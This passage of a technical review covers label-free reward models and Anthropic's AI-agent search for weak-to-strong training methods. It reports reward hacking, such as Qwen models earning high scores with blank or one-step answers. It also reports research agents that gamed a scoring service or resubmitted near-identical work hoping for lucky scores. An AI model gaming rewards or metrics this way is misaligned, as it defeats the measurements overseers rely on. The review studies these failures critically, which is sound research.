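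The judge could also be biased in the other direction, toward the label-free assistant. The label-free reward model takes its standard from what a Claude base model already associates with helpful, harmless and honest answers. The judge also began as a Claude base model and may have kept some of the same associations. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company make more of the same errors. If both Claude models overrate confident or thorough-sounding answers, the label-free assistant would learn to write such answers and the judge would favor them. The better scores on chat, where taste matters most, and the worse scores on math and code would fit this explanation, but they would also fit the researchers' explanation that human labels are better where answers are clearly right or wrong.

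Human evaluators, or a judge from another company, could help separate the two. But Wen and colleagues developed ICM to train models on tasks that people can't judge, and neither option would fully serve that purpose. On such tasks, a judge trained on human labels could mark down a better answer because the labelers would not have recognized it as better.

### Optimization pressure

The 2023 study did not test whether reward models trained on weak labels resist reward hacking, in which a chatbot learns to exploit a reward model's errors.

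Anthropic's results are mildly reassuring. After 250,000 episodes, the label-free assistant still scored as well as the human-supervised one on a separate, larger reward model. That model would have given empty or nonsensical answers low scores, so the crudest kinds of reward hacking evidently did not become common. Subtler kinds, such as flattery or padding, could have gone undetected if the larger model also rewards them. The results also don't show how either assistant would have done with much longer training.

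The most direct comparison is *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026), which trained a reward model to score each step of a mathematical solution. To get labels, the researchers put a plus sign after each step treated as correct and a minus sign after the first treated as wrong, then searched for the placement of signs to which a language model assigned the highest probability. The model was given several solutions at once, so the earlier ones served as examples for the later ones. This method is closely related to ICM and had a similar weakness. The score could be misleadingly high when every solution got the same label, and the researchers had to correct for it. The language model was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been instruction-tuned but not trained on labels for individual steps.

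For comparison, they trained an otherwise identical reward model on human labels for the same solutions. They then used each reward model as the only reward in training three smaller Qwen models for up to 532 steps.

| Model in training | Human-labeled reward model | Label-free reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hacked within 50 steps | No hacking |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Hacked after several hundred steps | No hacking |
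| Qwen2.5-7B | Hacked after about 30 steps | Hacked after about 100 steps |

The models also hacked the two reward models in different ways. With the human-labeled reward model, the Qwen models learned to output almost nothing, often just a line break, which still received a high score. With the label-free one, Qwen2.5-7B learned to write a single correct step and stop. For example, when asked for the sum of the solutions to |2n − 7| = 3, it split the equation into its two cases, solved neither, and received a score of 0.99.

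To find the cause, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third reward model with the ordinary supervised method, but on labels generated by the label-free model. The blank answers disappeared, but the model in training now put its whole solution into one long step. This counts as hacking because the reward model is meant to score separate steps. The difference seems to come mainly from the labels, not from how the label-free model was trained. It is still unclear why the human labels led to such high scores for blank answers.

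Where hacking did not occur, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 47.3% on three math benchmarks after training with the label-free reward model, compared with 43.2% after training with a reward for correct final answers. Here too, the reward model was useful for training despite its modest accuracy at finding errors, with F1 scores between 40 and 58 on four sets of solutions.

These experiments are good evidence that label-free training does not make a reward model unusually easy to exploit. But the hacking was easy to see because the answers suddenly became very short. Neither study tested whether a chatbot learned to agree with its users, which would cause no such sudden change.

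Some label-free methods use no reward model and instead reward a language model for being confident in its answers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He et al., 2026) found that this approach runs into limits as training is scaled up, although it remains useful on small datasets. The language model can raise its reward by becoming more certain of answers it already favors, including wrong ones. With a reward model that stays fixed during training, greater certainty doesn't change an answer's score, but the language model can still exploit any mistaken preferences the reward model learned from its own labels.

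One commenter on the announcement by Wen and colleagues had found that reward models trained in a simple weak-to-strong setup were poorly calibrated, meaning their stated probabilities did not match how often they were right. The commenter worried that overconfident rewards would encourage hacking. The researcher supervising follow-up experiments on ICM replied that hacking comes from rating bad answers above good ones, and that multiplying all scores by a constant shouldn't make this worse.

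The reply is right about rankings but leaves out the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best possible chatbot under RLHF depends on the reward divided by β, the size of that penalty, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty. An overconfident reward model would let the chatbot move further toward any answers the reward model overrates, unless the developers rescale the scores or raise β, neither of which requires labels. Identifying which individual scores are unreliable is harder, and as the commenter pointed out, calibrating a reward model for that purpose would take at least a few correct labels.

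## Reward models trained on web text, synthetic pairs and self-training

ICM has a model decide which of two answers is better. Other methods avoid that decision, either by building pairs in which one answer should be better by construction or by computing a reward directly from a model's probabilities. None of these methods needs new human preference labels, but each still uses human judgment somewhere.

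### Reward-based scaling

In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on ordinary web pages about mathematics. Their method, reward-based scaling, treats a page's actual continuation as the preferred answer.

1. Join the pages into one long stream of text and cut it into chunks of 1,536 tokens.
2. Split each chunk into a prefix of 512 tokens, which serves as the prompt, and a suffix of 1,024 tokens, which serves as the answer.
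3. Put 32 chunks into a batch and score every suffix as an answer to every prefix.
4. For each prefix, count its own suffix as preferred and the other 31 as rejected. Average the usual Bradley–Terry loss over all 992 comparisons.
5. Add a small penalty on the squares of the scores, which keeps them near zero.

The researchers used 11 million tokens, which is only about 7,200 chunks but yields about 220,000 comparisons.

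The method works much better when the wrong suffixes are hard to rule out. If a prefix ends halfway through a problem about the height of a room, a suffix about optics is easy to reject, but one from further down the same page of geometry exercises is not. Neighboring chunks often come from the same page, so a batch contains many of these hard-to-reject suffixes. When the researchers cut the text only at the ends of sentences, they had to discard many passages, and fewer neighbors ended up together. The gain on RewardBench 2 fell from 7.7 points to 0.8. With 8 chunks per batch instead of 32, the gain was 1.0 points.

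The 7.7-point gain is the largest average gain in the study, and the largest on the math subset was 16.1 points. Safety also improved by up to 5.4 points in the same experiment, although the training text was all about math. These are peak gains, taken from different points in training, and finding them requires correct labels. In the run that cut text only at sentence ends, the average rose by 0.8 points while the three groups of subsets that make it up rose by 4.6, 1.7 and 3.5, so these gains cannot all come from the same checkpoint.

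Before training, a reward model built on the 3-billion-parameter Llama base model scores about 26% on RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25%. Fan and colleagues raised its score to 36.2%. Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model of the same size trained on 26 million curated preference pairs, scores 74.7%. The best web-text model reached 57.0%, fifth among 11 reward models with 7 billion parameters. But it began as a Qwen chat model, and the Qwen models scored higher than the Llama ones even before this training.

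### An untrained reward model as a control

The web-text models came closer to the supervised ones in best-of-N selection, where a chatbot writes up to 32 answers and the reward model picks one. Skywork was still better in most settings, but the Qwen-based web-text model matched or beat at least one of two Skywork models in several cases, including a set of competition math problems. The penalty on large scores mattered here because best-of-N takes the highest-scoring answer, so one wildly inflated score can spoil the choice. Without the penalty, accuracy on grade-school math peaked at a small N and then fell below that of random selection.

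The researchers also used the Qwen-based reward model to train two Llama chatbots on math problems. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved, taking the best result from five passes through the data. The "untrained" reward model is the same Qwen model with a randomly initialized output layer and no reward training.

| Reward model used | 3B chatbot, MATH | 3B chatbot, GSM8K | 8B chatbot, MATH | 8B chatbot, GSM8K |
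|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.8 | 78.9 | 42.3 | 87.6 |
| Untrained | 39.9 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 87.9 |
| Web text | 42.0 | 82.3 | 43.7 | 88.6 |
| Skywork, 3B | 43.9 | 81.9 | 46.5 | 88.4 |
| Skywork, 8B | 41.9 | 83.3 | 44.7 | 88.2 |

The reward model trained on web text looks competitive with the supervised one, but so does an untrained reward model. The smaller chatbot gained 15.2 points on MATH with the web-text reward model and 13.1 with the untrained one, so it may mostly have learned something unrelated to the quality of the reward, such as finishing its answer within the 512-token limit. Training the reward model on web text added only 0.7 to 2.1 points, though it helped in all four columns. The experiment is a poor test of whether web text can replace preference labels, because Skywork's labels hardly helped either.

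The training task also doesn't require a reward model to recognize a correct answer. If a web page follows a question with a wrong solution, training treats that solution as the preferred one. The reward model has to learn which text belongs with which prompt, which helps it reject irrelevant or incoherent answers. Supervised reward models may have a similar weakness. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, a 2025 study of reward models on reasoning problems, concluded that they evaluate a solution's logical structure rather than its correctness.

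### Self-taught evaluators

An older method, *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta, 2024), deliberately generates the worse answer in each pair. It trains a judge, a language model that reads two answers, writes out its reasoning and then names the better one. The judge started as the chat version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters.

1. Take a prompt from a collection of real user requests, and have a chat model answer it.
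2. Have the chat model write a similar but different prompt and answer that one well. If the user asked for a list in descending order, for instance, the new prompt might ask for ascending order.
3. Treat the second answer as the worse answer to the original prompt.
4. Have the judge compare the two answers 15 times. Keep one line of reasoning that reached the right verdict, and discard the pair if none did.
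5. Fine-tune the original Llama model on the reasoning that survived, and use the result as the judge in the next round.

The second answer is well written, so the judge can't spot it by its style. When the researchers asked for a bad answer instead, the judge scored about 3 points lower on RewardBench. The fourth step limits what the judge can learn, because the judge never trains on a pair it got wrong all 15 times.

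The judge's RewardBench score rose from 75.4 to 88.3 over five rounds. The researchers also ran the same procedure with about 10,000 human annotations from the HelpSteer2 dataset instead of the synthetic pairs.

| Judge | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75.4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| Synthetic pairs, five rounds | 88.3 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 |
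| Human labels, three rounds | 87.0 | 95.0 | 74.2 | 91.2 | 87.8 |

Training on the synthetic pairs gave a higher overall score than training on human labels because of a 10-point lead on hard chat, where some of the rejected answers respond to a slightly different prompt, as in the synthetic pairs. On reasoning, training on human labels scored almost 7 points higher, even though the synthetic pairs came from reasoning prompts. The method raised the judge's RewardBench score by 13 points, but the gains on other tests were smaller. Agreement with people on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations with human votes, rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%, and accuracy on held-out HelpSteer2 pairs rose from 65.5% to 71.0%. The method clearly improved the judge, but the RewardBench gain overstates how much better it became at predicting what people prefer.

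### How the rejected answers shape the reward

In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) worked out what a reward model learns from synthetic pairs. Several of them had worked on reward-based scaling, and they applied a similar idea to images. The preferred answer was an existing caption, and the rejected one was usually the same caption with a small change, such as a blue fence instead of a red one. The researchers froze the language model and trained only a single linear layer on its hidden states.

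If p(y | x) is the probability of an answer among the preferred ones and q(y | x) its probability among the rejected ones, the ideal score for comparisons across different examples is

s(x, y) = (1/β) log(p(y | x) / q(y | x)) + C,

where β and C are constants. With β = 1, an answer that is four times as common among the originals as among the altered copies gets a score of log 4 = 1.39 plus the constant. The score measures how little an answer resembles the rejected examples and has, in the paper's words, "no term for how wrong it is". A serious mistake of a kind that the alterations never produce can therefore score well.

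When the rejected captions all came from other images, as the rejected suffixes in reward-based scaling come from other chunks, the reward model judged 99% of its training pairs correctly but did worse on the benchmark than the language model had before this training. When the rejected captions were a model's own and the preferred ones were human, accuracy fell to 36%, below chance, because the reward model could learn to tell human captions from model captions instead of detecting errors. When the rejected captions were made with small edits, the largest reward model reached 72.4% on a public benchmark of image questions, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o.

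Two versions of the reward model, trained on different halves of the edits, had nearly equal accuracy on one benchmark but differed by 6.4 points in detecting invented details. Benchmark accuracy also didn't predict which reward model would pick the best of 16 answers. Training on the captioning model's own mistakes, which a program found by checking captions against lists of the objects in each image, did help with this choice. It reduced the share of captions with invented objects by 5.1 points, but accuracy on the image-question benchmark fell from 66.9% to 61.5% for the smallest model.

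A similar experiment on video also had mixed results. *IsoVRBench* (2026) describes a reward model trained on 160,000 pairs of videos in which one of each pair had been deliberately made worse. The model scored 60.1 on one benchmark, compared with 56.3 for a counterpart trained on human preferences, but scored 1.7 to 5.2 points lower than the counterpart on three others.

### Self-training from labeled data

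*GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2025; presented at AAAI 2026) used unlabeled data to extend a large labeled dataset. Its reward model writes an explanation before giving its verdict. Few preference datasets include explanations, so a second model supplies them.

1. Train an explaining model on 40,500 preference pairs for which people had written feedback and comparisons. Given a pair and its label, it learns to write a justification.
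2. Use it to add justifications to a million labeled pairs from public datasets, and train the reward model on the result.
3. Have the reward model label 500,000 new examples. Take a majority vote over several attempts, and drop the labels it is unsure of.
4. Have the explaining model justify the labels that remain, add them to the training data, and retrain the reward model. Do this three times with new examples.
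5. Fine-tune the reward model once more on the pairs with human explanations.

The explaining model writes several justifications for each label, and the method favors those that are likely for that pair but unlikely otherwise. This filters out stock phrases that could justify any verdict.

The finished model, based on a Llama chat model with 8 billion parameters, scored 85.7% on RM-Bench, another benchmark of preference pairs. An ordinary reward model trained on the same labels scored 76.0%, and one that generates its verdict as text scored 79.2%. The unlabeled examples' contribution to the gain is hard to isolate because GRAM-R² also had the explanations. In a test with different amounts of data, most of the improvement came from the first 1.5 million examples, a mix of labeled and unlabeled ones. The result is good evidence that a company with many labels can get more out of them, but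 it is little help in deciding what to do without any labels.

In step 3, the reward model may train on its own mistakes. The majority vote does not remove a consistent bias, and the explaining model will then justify the biased labels, since its task is to produce an argument for whatever label it receives.

### Rewards read from a model's probabilities

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, did not train a reward model at all. They argue that every language model already contains one, which they call the endogenous reward:

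r(x, y) = α log π(y | x) + V(x).

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to the answer, α is a constant, and V(x) depends only on the prompt. V(x) cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt, so the more probable answer gets the higher reward. Unlike DPO's implicit reward, this requires no comparison to an untuned model. Adding up log-probabilities favors short answers. If every token has a probability of 0.8, an answer of 10 tokens gets −2.2 and one of 100 tokens gets −22.3.

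The justification comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an expert's goal from the expert's behavior. Li, Xu and colleagues prove that ordinary next-word training solves one version of this problem, with the writers of the training text as the experts. The quality of the reward therefore depends on the assumption that those writers were close to optimal, which is reasonable for a carefully chosen set of model answers but much less so for the web.

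They also prove that the preference probabilities from this reward differ from the true ones by at most αHε/2, where H is the length of the answer in tokens and ε is the largest error in the log-probability of any token. With α = 1 and an error of only 0.01, the bound reaches 1 at 200 tokens. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative for answers of 200 tokens or more.

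On RM-Bench, the endogenous reward of a Qwen chat model with 7 billion parameters scored 70.2%, compared with 70.1% for the best trained reward model in the comparison. GRAM-R² has since scored far higher. The endogenous reward's accuracy varied widely by subject. It was right on 91.2% of safety pairs and 84.7% of chat pairs, where chat training had already taught the model how to respond. On math and code, where one answer was correct and the other was not, it was right on only 56.7% and 53.2% of pairs, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

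Using the endogenous reward to train a Qwen math model raised its average on five math benchmarks from 33.0% to 38.8%. The gain is hard to interpret because random rewards can also raise Qwen models' scores. In theory, this training also works only once, because the trained model is already the best possible one for its own reward. The researchers warn that a model rewarded this way could reinforce its own biases, including factual errors.

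In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in creative writing. If the reward is the log-probability of each token, a model maximizes it by always choosing the most probable token, and the text becomes formulaic. Scores on most writing tests still rose, but the writing became less varied. Their correction adds a reward for tokens that became more probable when the model trained on good writing, with less weight on tokens that were already very likely. This helped, but it requires a collection of good writing, and reference answers during training, so someone has to decide which writing is good.

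### Where human judgment still enters

Reward models trained without new preference labels can still depend on human judgment. *WildReward* (2026) is the clearest example. It replaces annotated pairs with users' reactions in real conversations, so people still evaluate the answers, but without being asked to. People contribute less directly to the other methods.

| Method | Sources of human judgment |
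|---|---|
| Reward-based scaling | Human-written web pages selected for quality; chat-tuned starting models in two of four cases; benchmark labels used to find the peak gains |
| Self-taught evaluators | Chat-tuned models; prompts from real users; the rule that an answer to a different prompt is worse |
| Edited captions | Existing captions; the rule that an edited caption is worse; labeled data used to choose which layer of the model to read |
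| GRAM-R² | 40,500 human explanations; a million labeled pairs; a chat-tuned starting model |
| Endogenous reward | The text the model learned from; chat tuning in the benchmark tests |

Chat tuning is probably the most important of these. A chat model has already learned what a good answer looks like from people, or from models trained on people's judgments. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a model that is already reasonably aligned with human preferences. Fan and colleagues' Llama results are the cleanest test without chat tuning, and they were also the lowest scores the team reported. ICM also starts from a base model, but it relies on human text and a person's description of the task.

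The main reason to remove these sources is that on tasks too hard for people to judge, labels from a model trained on human judgments could be wrong in the same way as people's own labels. Cost is a weaker reason. Fan and colleagues estimate the cost of having GPT-4o write and judge all the answers in ten public preference datasets. Their figures add up to about $5,700 for 850,000 pairs, or less than a cent each.

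### Tasks that people cannot judge

GRAM-R² and *WildReward* are the least useful for such tasks. GRAM-R² extends a standard that it learned from existing labels. *WildReward* depends on users noticing bad answers, and they can't complain about errors they can't see.

Reward-based scaling and the endogenous reward can score an answer to any question, however hard. But they learn from what people wrote, and when people usually get a question wrong, their common mistake is both a natural continuation and a probable one. A correct proof that no human could have found might look less like a real web page than a familiar but flawed argument does. Burns and colleagues worried about this imitation saliency as a side effect of bad labels, but here human writing is itself the training target.

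The counterargument is that human text also teaches general skills, such as noticing when a step doesn't follow from the one before, and that these could apply to work beyond human ability. Safety improved after training on math pages, which suggests that something general can transfer. But the endogenous reward scored near chance on math and code, even though people can judge those tasks and have written a great deal about them, and this is a reason for doubt.

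Deliberately worsened answers are more promising because the label comes from how the researchers made the pair, so nobody has to understand either answer. One could change a single step in a proof too long for anyone to check and still be fairly sure which version is worse. The method requires the originals to be right more often than not. In a simplified model, Li, Fan and colleagues show that a reward model trained on edited copies scores correct answers above incorrect ones by log(η / (1 − η)), where η is the share of originals that are correct. This margin is 2.2 when 90% are correct, zero at 50%, and negative below that, so the reward model would score wrong answers higher. On problems beyond human ability, people may not know whether most of the originals are correct.

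Planted errors may also differ from the errors a strong model makes by itself. The captioning experiment suggests training on the model's real mistakes instead, but it needed a program to find them. Such programs exist for formal proofs and some code but not for research plans or advice, where the reward model would have to learn from planted errors alone.

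## Automated search for weak-to-strong methods

In April 2026, researchers at Anthropic returned to the original problem of training a strong student on a weak supervisor's preference labels, but this time they had AI agents search for a training method. The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with about 0.10 for reward modeling in 2023. The 0.97 result is less reliable than it looks, mainly because the agents could check every idea against the test labels.

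### The task and the human baseline

Wen and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the weak supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the strong student. The supervisor performed better than chance, and both models were small enough to fine-tune in less than two hours. The training pairs came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The test set combined new pairs from both datasets with pairs from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, so it also measured how well a student generalized to unfamiliar data. As in the ICM experiments, the student was given both answers and predicted the probability that the first was better.

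Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers:

- training on all the weak labels, as in 2023
- training only on the labels the supervisor is confident about
- label-free elicitation
- critic training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach the strong model to write critiques that help the weak supervisor choose

The best of these reached a PGR of 0.23, and most of the study's baselines scored around 0.2.

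Label-free elicitation recovered at most 23% of the gap on this data, far below ICM's results on Alpaca. But in this study the base model labeled pairs without examples in the prompt, and Shrivastava and colleagues had found that examples help a great deal, even when their labels are random. According to SourcePulse's *automated-w2s-research*, a summary of the study's public code, the researchers also wrote a version with examples but left it out of the main experiments because Qwen3-4B-Base is poor at learning from them. The low score may be due more to this small model than to label-free elicitation in general.

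### The search

The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each worked in its own sandbox, with code for the baselines and tools for training models. They posted their findings to a shared forum and could download one another's code. The sandboxes contained no correct labels. To test an idea, an agent sent its student's predictions to a remote scoring service, which returned a PGR.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), each agent started with a different and deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. The agents did much worse in a separate run without such suggestions. They soon settled on similar ideas, and their best PGR was a little under three times the human baseline, so below 0.69. A fixed workflow also hurt their results. They did better when they could run a low-compute experiment first and do a full training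 run only if it worked.

With different starting points, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97 in five days and 800 hours of combined work. The search cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Wen and colleagues worried that the methods would turn into long lists of tricks that only worked on one dataset. The methods did become more complicated at first, but later their complexity hardly changed while PGR continued to rise.

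### Rewarding consistent answers

One discovered method, with a PGR of 0.93, starts from contrast-consistent search (CCS), an older label-free technique that trains a small probe on a model's hidden states. The method has five steps.

1. Train a CCS probe on each layer of the strong model, using every pair in both orders, and keep the probe with the lowest loss. To decide which of its two groups contains the better answers, choose the interpretation that agrees with the weak labels on most pairs.
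2. Give each training pair a weight. If the probe and the weak supervisor agree, the weight is the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, it is the lower one multiplied by a small number ε.
3. Draw a new training set in which heavier pairs appear more often, and train the student on it once, with each pair in both orders.
4. Adjust the student further so that its answers become more confident and more consistent when the two options are swapped. This step uses no labels.
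5. Repeat everything with 16 random seeds and combine the 16 students' predictions, leaving out the most extreme 15% at each end.

Suppose the probe is 90% confident and the supervisor 70%. If they agree, the pair gets a weight of 0.9. If they disagree and ε is 0.1, it gets 0.07, so it appears about a thirteenth as often.

This filtering can help even if the probe is not very accurate. If the supervisor is right on 65% of pairs and the probe on 60%, with independent errors, both are right on 39% of pairs and both are wrong on 14%. Where they agree, the label is therefore right 39/53 = 74% of the time. This falls to 68% if the probe is right on only 53% of pairs, the accuracy of CCS on Alpaca in the ICM study. Like a majority vote, the filtering doesn't remove errors that the supervisor and probe share.

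The fourth step uses an evolution strategy, which improves a model by trying random changes. Let p be the student's probability that the first answer is better, and p′ the same probability after the two answers have swapped places. If the student judges only the answers and not their positions, p′ equals 1 − p. The method scores the student on 200 random training pairs by averaging

(1 − |p − (1 − p′)|) · |2p − 1|.

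The first factor measures consistency and the second measures confidence. The table gives the score for three invented cases.

| Student's behavior | p | p′ | Consistency | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the same answer in both orders | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Prefers whichever answer comes first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Has no preference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

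At each iteration, the method draws a random change δ to a small set of added weights, then scores the student once with δ added and once with δ subtracted. It then moves the weights θ in the better direction:

θ ← θ + α · (F⁺ − F⁻)/(2σ) · δ,

where F⁺ and F⁻ are the two scores, σ is the typical size of the random changes and α sets the size of the step.

The score combines the same two ideas as the CCS loss, but the method applies them to the student instead of a small probe. The score also has the same weakness, since a student that always prefers the longer answer could get the highest score. This step can improve the student or strengthen a bias, depending on what the student learned from the weak labels in the previous step.

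The last step, averaging 16 models over both orders, usually makes predictions more accurate, whatever labels the models learned from. If the strong ceiling was a single model trained in the ordinary way, part of the 0.93 comes from this averaging rather than from better use of weak labels.

### Estimating when the supervisor is wrong

Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, replaces the weak labels with probabilities that combine the supervisor's choice with the strong model's own prediction. The method prompts the untrained base model to pick the better answer, for instance using three prompts with the answers in both orders. Each time, it records log p(A) − log p(B), the log-probability margin of the reply "A" over "B". The six margins give a prior probability π that A is better.

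The method then estimates how reliable the supervisor is on different kinds of pairs. It describes each pair by four features: the supervisor's confidence, the average margin, how much the margins vary, and whether the margins agree with the weak label. From these features it predicts two numbers. One is t, the probability that the supervisor picks A when A is really better. The other is f, the probability that it picks A when B is really better. Nobody knows which answer is really better, so the method chooses the formulas for t and f that make the supervisor's actual choices as probable as possible, given that it should pick A with probability

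πt + (1 − π)f.

Bayes' rule then combines the two sources. If the supervisor picked B, the probability that A is nevertheless better is

π(1 − t) / (π(1 − t) + (1 − π)(1 − f)).

For example, the base model might give A a 70% probability of being better when the supervisor picked B. If, on pairs of this kind, the supervisor picks A 60% of the time when A is better and 30% of the time when B is better, then it picks B 40% and 70% of the time, respectively. Multiplying by the base model's probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 for A and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for B, so A's new probability is 0.28 / 0.49 = 57%. The new label slightly favors A, even though the supervisor picked B. The table shows how the result depends on the supervisor's reliability.

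| Supervisor on this kind of pair | t | f | Probability that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 90% | 10% | 21% |
| Unreliable | 60% | 30% | 57% |
| No better than chance | 50% | 50% | 70% |

The student trains on these probabilities after an adjustment that makes confident ones more extreme and uncertain ones less so. Its predictions should be better than the base model's initial ones, so the method uses them to re-estimate the supervisor's reliability, recalculates the labels and retrains the student. It repeats this cycle, known as expectation–maximization (EM), twice. The final student is a single model and needs no averaging.

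The method's main weakness is how it estimates reliability. When the base model is confident in A and the supervisor keeps picking B, the calculation tends to rate the supervisor as unreliable, although the base model could be the one that is wrong. The calculation also treats the two models' picks as independent evidence. In the example above, the probability rises to 82% if both models pick A, but if they both picked A because it is longer, the second pick should not have counted. A related technique did not help Kohli's panel of judges.

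### Three simpler methods

Wen and colleagues also describe three methods that need less machinery.

| Method | Treatment of the weak labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap density | Train on the half of the pairs whose labels best fit the strong model's internal representations | 0.75 |
| MDL curriculum | Train twice on the half with the most confident labels, then three times on all pairs with smaller steps | 0.68 |
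| Epiplexity | Train on all pairs, but soften the labels of those that a trial run hardly learned | 0.62 |

Overlap density resembles ICM's mutual predictability. One part of the overlap density score measures how well a simple classifier trained on other pairs predicts a pair's weak label. Another part measures whether similar pairs have the same label. Unlike ICM, which generates its own labels, overlap density only sorts existing ones.

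The curriculum is the most surprising of the three because its method is so similar to one of the human baselines. Training only on confident labels had a PGR of at most 0.23, while training on confident labels first and the rest afterwards reached 0.68. The two researchers may have missed an easy improvement, in which case the baseline of 0.23 is well below what ordinary methods can do, or some of the 0.68 may be luck.

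### Selection on the test set

Luck could have raised the top score, because the agents could submit unlimited predictions and each submission returned a score on the test set. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially made the test set a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. The highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. If 100 equally good methods each have a random error of 0.05 in their PGR, the best score will be about 0.125 above that method's true value on average. Under those assumptions, picking the highest score could make a method with a true PGR of 0.85 appear to reach 0.97, but it could not account for most of the increase from 0.23 to 0.97.

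The true effect could be larger, because the agents used the scores hundreds of times to decide what to try next, not only to pick a winner at the end. Some agents also gamed the score in ways no researcher had predicted. Anthropic reports that the team detected and disqualified these entries. According to Wen and colleagues, limiting submissions suppressed the problem only when the limit was very strict, at about ten submissions in hundreds of hours.

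Another team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organization, saw similar behavior in its automated research. *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes agents on two quite different tasks resubmitting nearly identical work, hoping for a lucky score. Neither task involved weak supervision, but this suggests that the problem is common when agents compete for a high score on a noisy test.

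A more basic objection is that, although the discovered methods don't train on correct labels, the agents chose the methods and their settings using the scoring service, which had those labels. This is a much heavier use of the true labels than the early stopping that Burns and colleagues called cheating. A task that people can't judge would have no scoring service, so developers would have to use a method found on easier tasks and trust that it still works. The results on new tasks are therefore more informative than the 0.97.

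Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss automated safety research in general in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They cite this study as an example of agents optimizing a metric, and argue that people still have to judge whether the results hold outside the experiment and whether the agents improved what the metric is supposed to measure. They think human judgment about such questions is often systematically wrong.

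Some critics question the comparison with people. The forum post *takes on automating alignment* suggests that humans would have won if they had run as many experiments. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' 800. The people were also tuning existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the human comparison as bounded. This is a fair objection to the claim that agents are better researchers. It matters less for weak supervision, where the important comparison is with the strong ceiling, which doesn't depend on how hard the two people worked.

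The ceiling may have been unusually easy to reach, though. It comes from a model trained on correct HelpSteer labels, while part of the test set came from other datasets. Le and colleagues found a loss of accuracy on unfamiliar datasets, which correct labels don't prevent. A method that relies more on the base model's judgment could lose less accuracy, and so approach the ceiling partly because the ceiling is low.

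### Transfer to math and code

Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' best methods on two new tasks, judging whether math solutions were correct and whether programs were correct. They could adjust a method's settings for the new task but could not add or remove parts. As with chat, the test sets included unfamiliar material, here problems from the AIME mathematics competition and programming problems harder than those in the training data.

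The method that had reached 0.97 on chat preferences reached 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code. The other method reached 0.75 on math but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on answers the strong model gave without any training, and those answers were much less accurate on code than on math.

The 0.94 on math is good evidence that the best method didn't succeed only through lucky choices on one test set. Even the 0.47 on code was about twice the best human-tuned method's score. But two things weaken this evidence. First, the math and code datasets contain patterns that reveal many of the labels without judging the solutions. The researchers didn't use these datasets for the search because the agents kept finding such patterns, and a method that picks them up by accident can also do well on the harder test problems. Second, math and code problems have right answers. In 2023, weak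 supervision worked much better on such tasks than on preferences, so success on math doesn't show that the method would work on another set of preferences.

### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

The researchers tried one method, the posterior-label method based on Bayes' rule, on a much larger model. They used it to train Claude Sonnet 4 on production data about which chat responses are more helpful, with the infrastructure that Anthropic uses for its released models. The best configuration improved accuracy by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

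Wen and colleagues traced the failure to the first step, where the base model's margins between the two answers were too small to correct many labels. In the worked example, if the base model gives A a probability of 52% instead of 70% and the unreliable supervisor picks B, the probability that A is better falls from 57% to 38%, so the label stays B. When the prior is close to 50%, the method agrees with the supervisor on nearly every pair where the supervisor is better than chance, so the student learns from much the same labels as before.

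They suspect that they elicited the model's judgments too crudely. They had it reply with only a single "A" or "B", without letting it reason first, and they did not compare the probabilities it assigned to longer continuations. This explanation is plausible because the same base model did well on RewardBench after training on its own labels, so it contains a lot of information about which answers people prefer. But production data probably contain more close comparisons than RewardBench, and better elicitation might still produce small margins on those because the model may lack information about what Anthropic's annotators would choose.

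According to the full report, the trial tested the posterior-label method, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the small models. It is often taken as a test of the best method, which had a PGR of 0.97. Anthropic's own summary describes it that way, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning method's effect had vanished in production. A single attempt with the posterior-label method is little evidence of how the best method would do on a production model.

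A method can depend heavily on the models it was developed for. Wen and colleagues say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of one dataset and one pair of models. Methods that work on small models may fail on larger ones, or vice versa. The agents mostly failed with methods that used reinforcement learning or examples in a prompt because the small models were not capable enough, but the same methods might have worked on Claude Sonnet 4. Searching directly on large models would avoid this problem, but each experiment would cost far more.

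### The August 2026 follow-up

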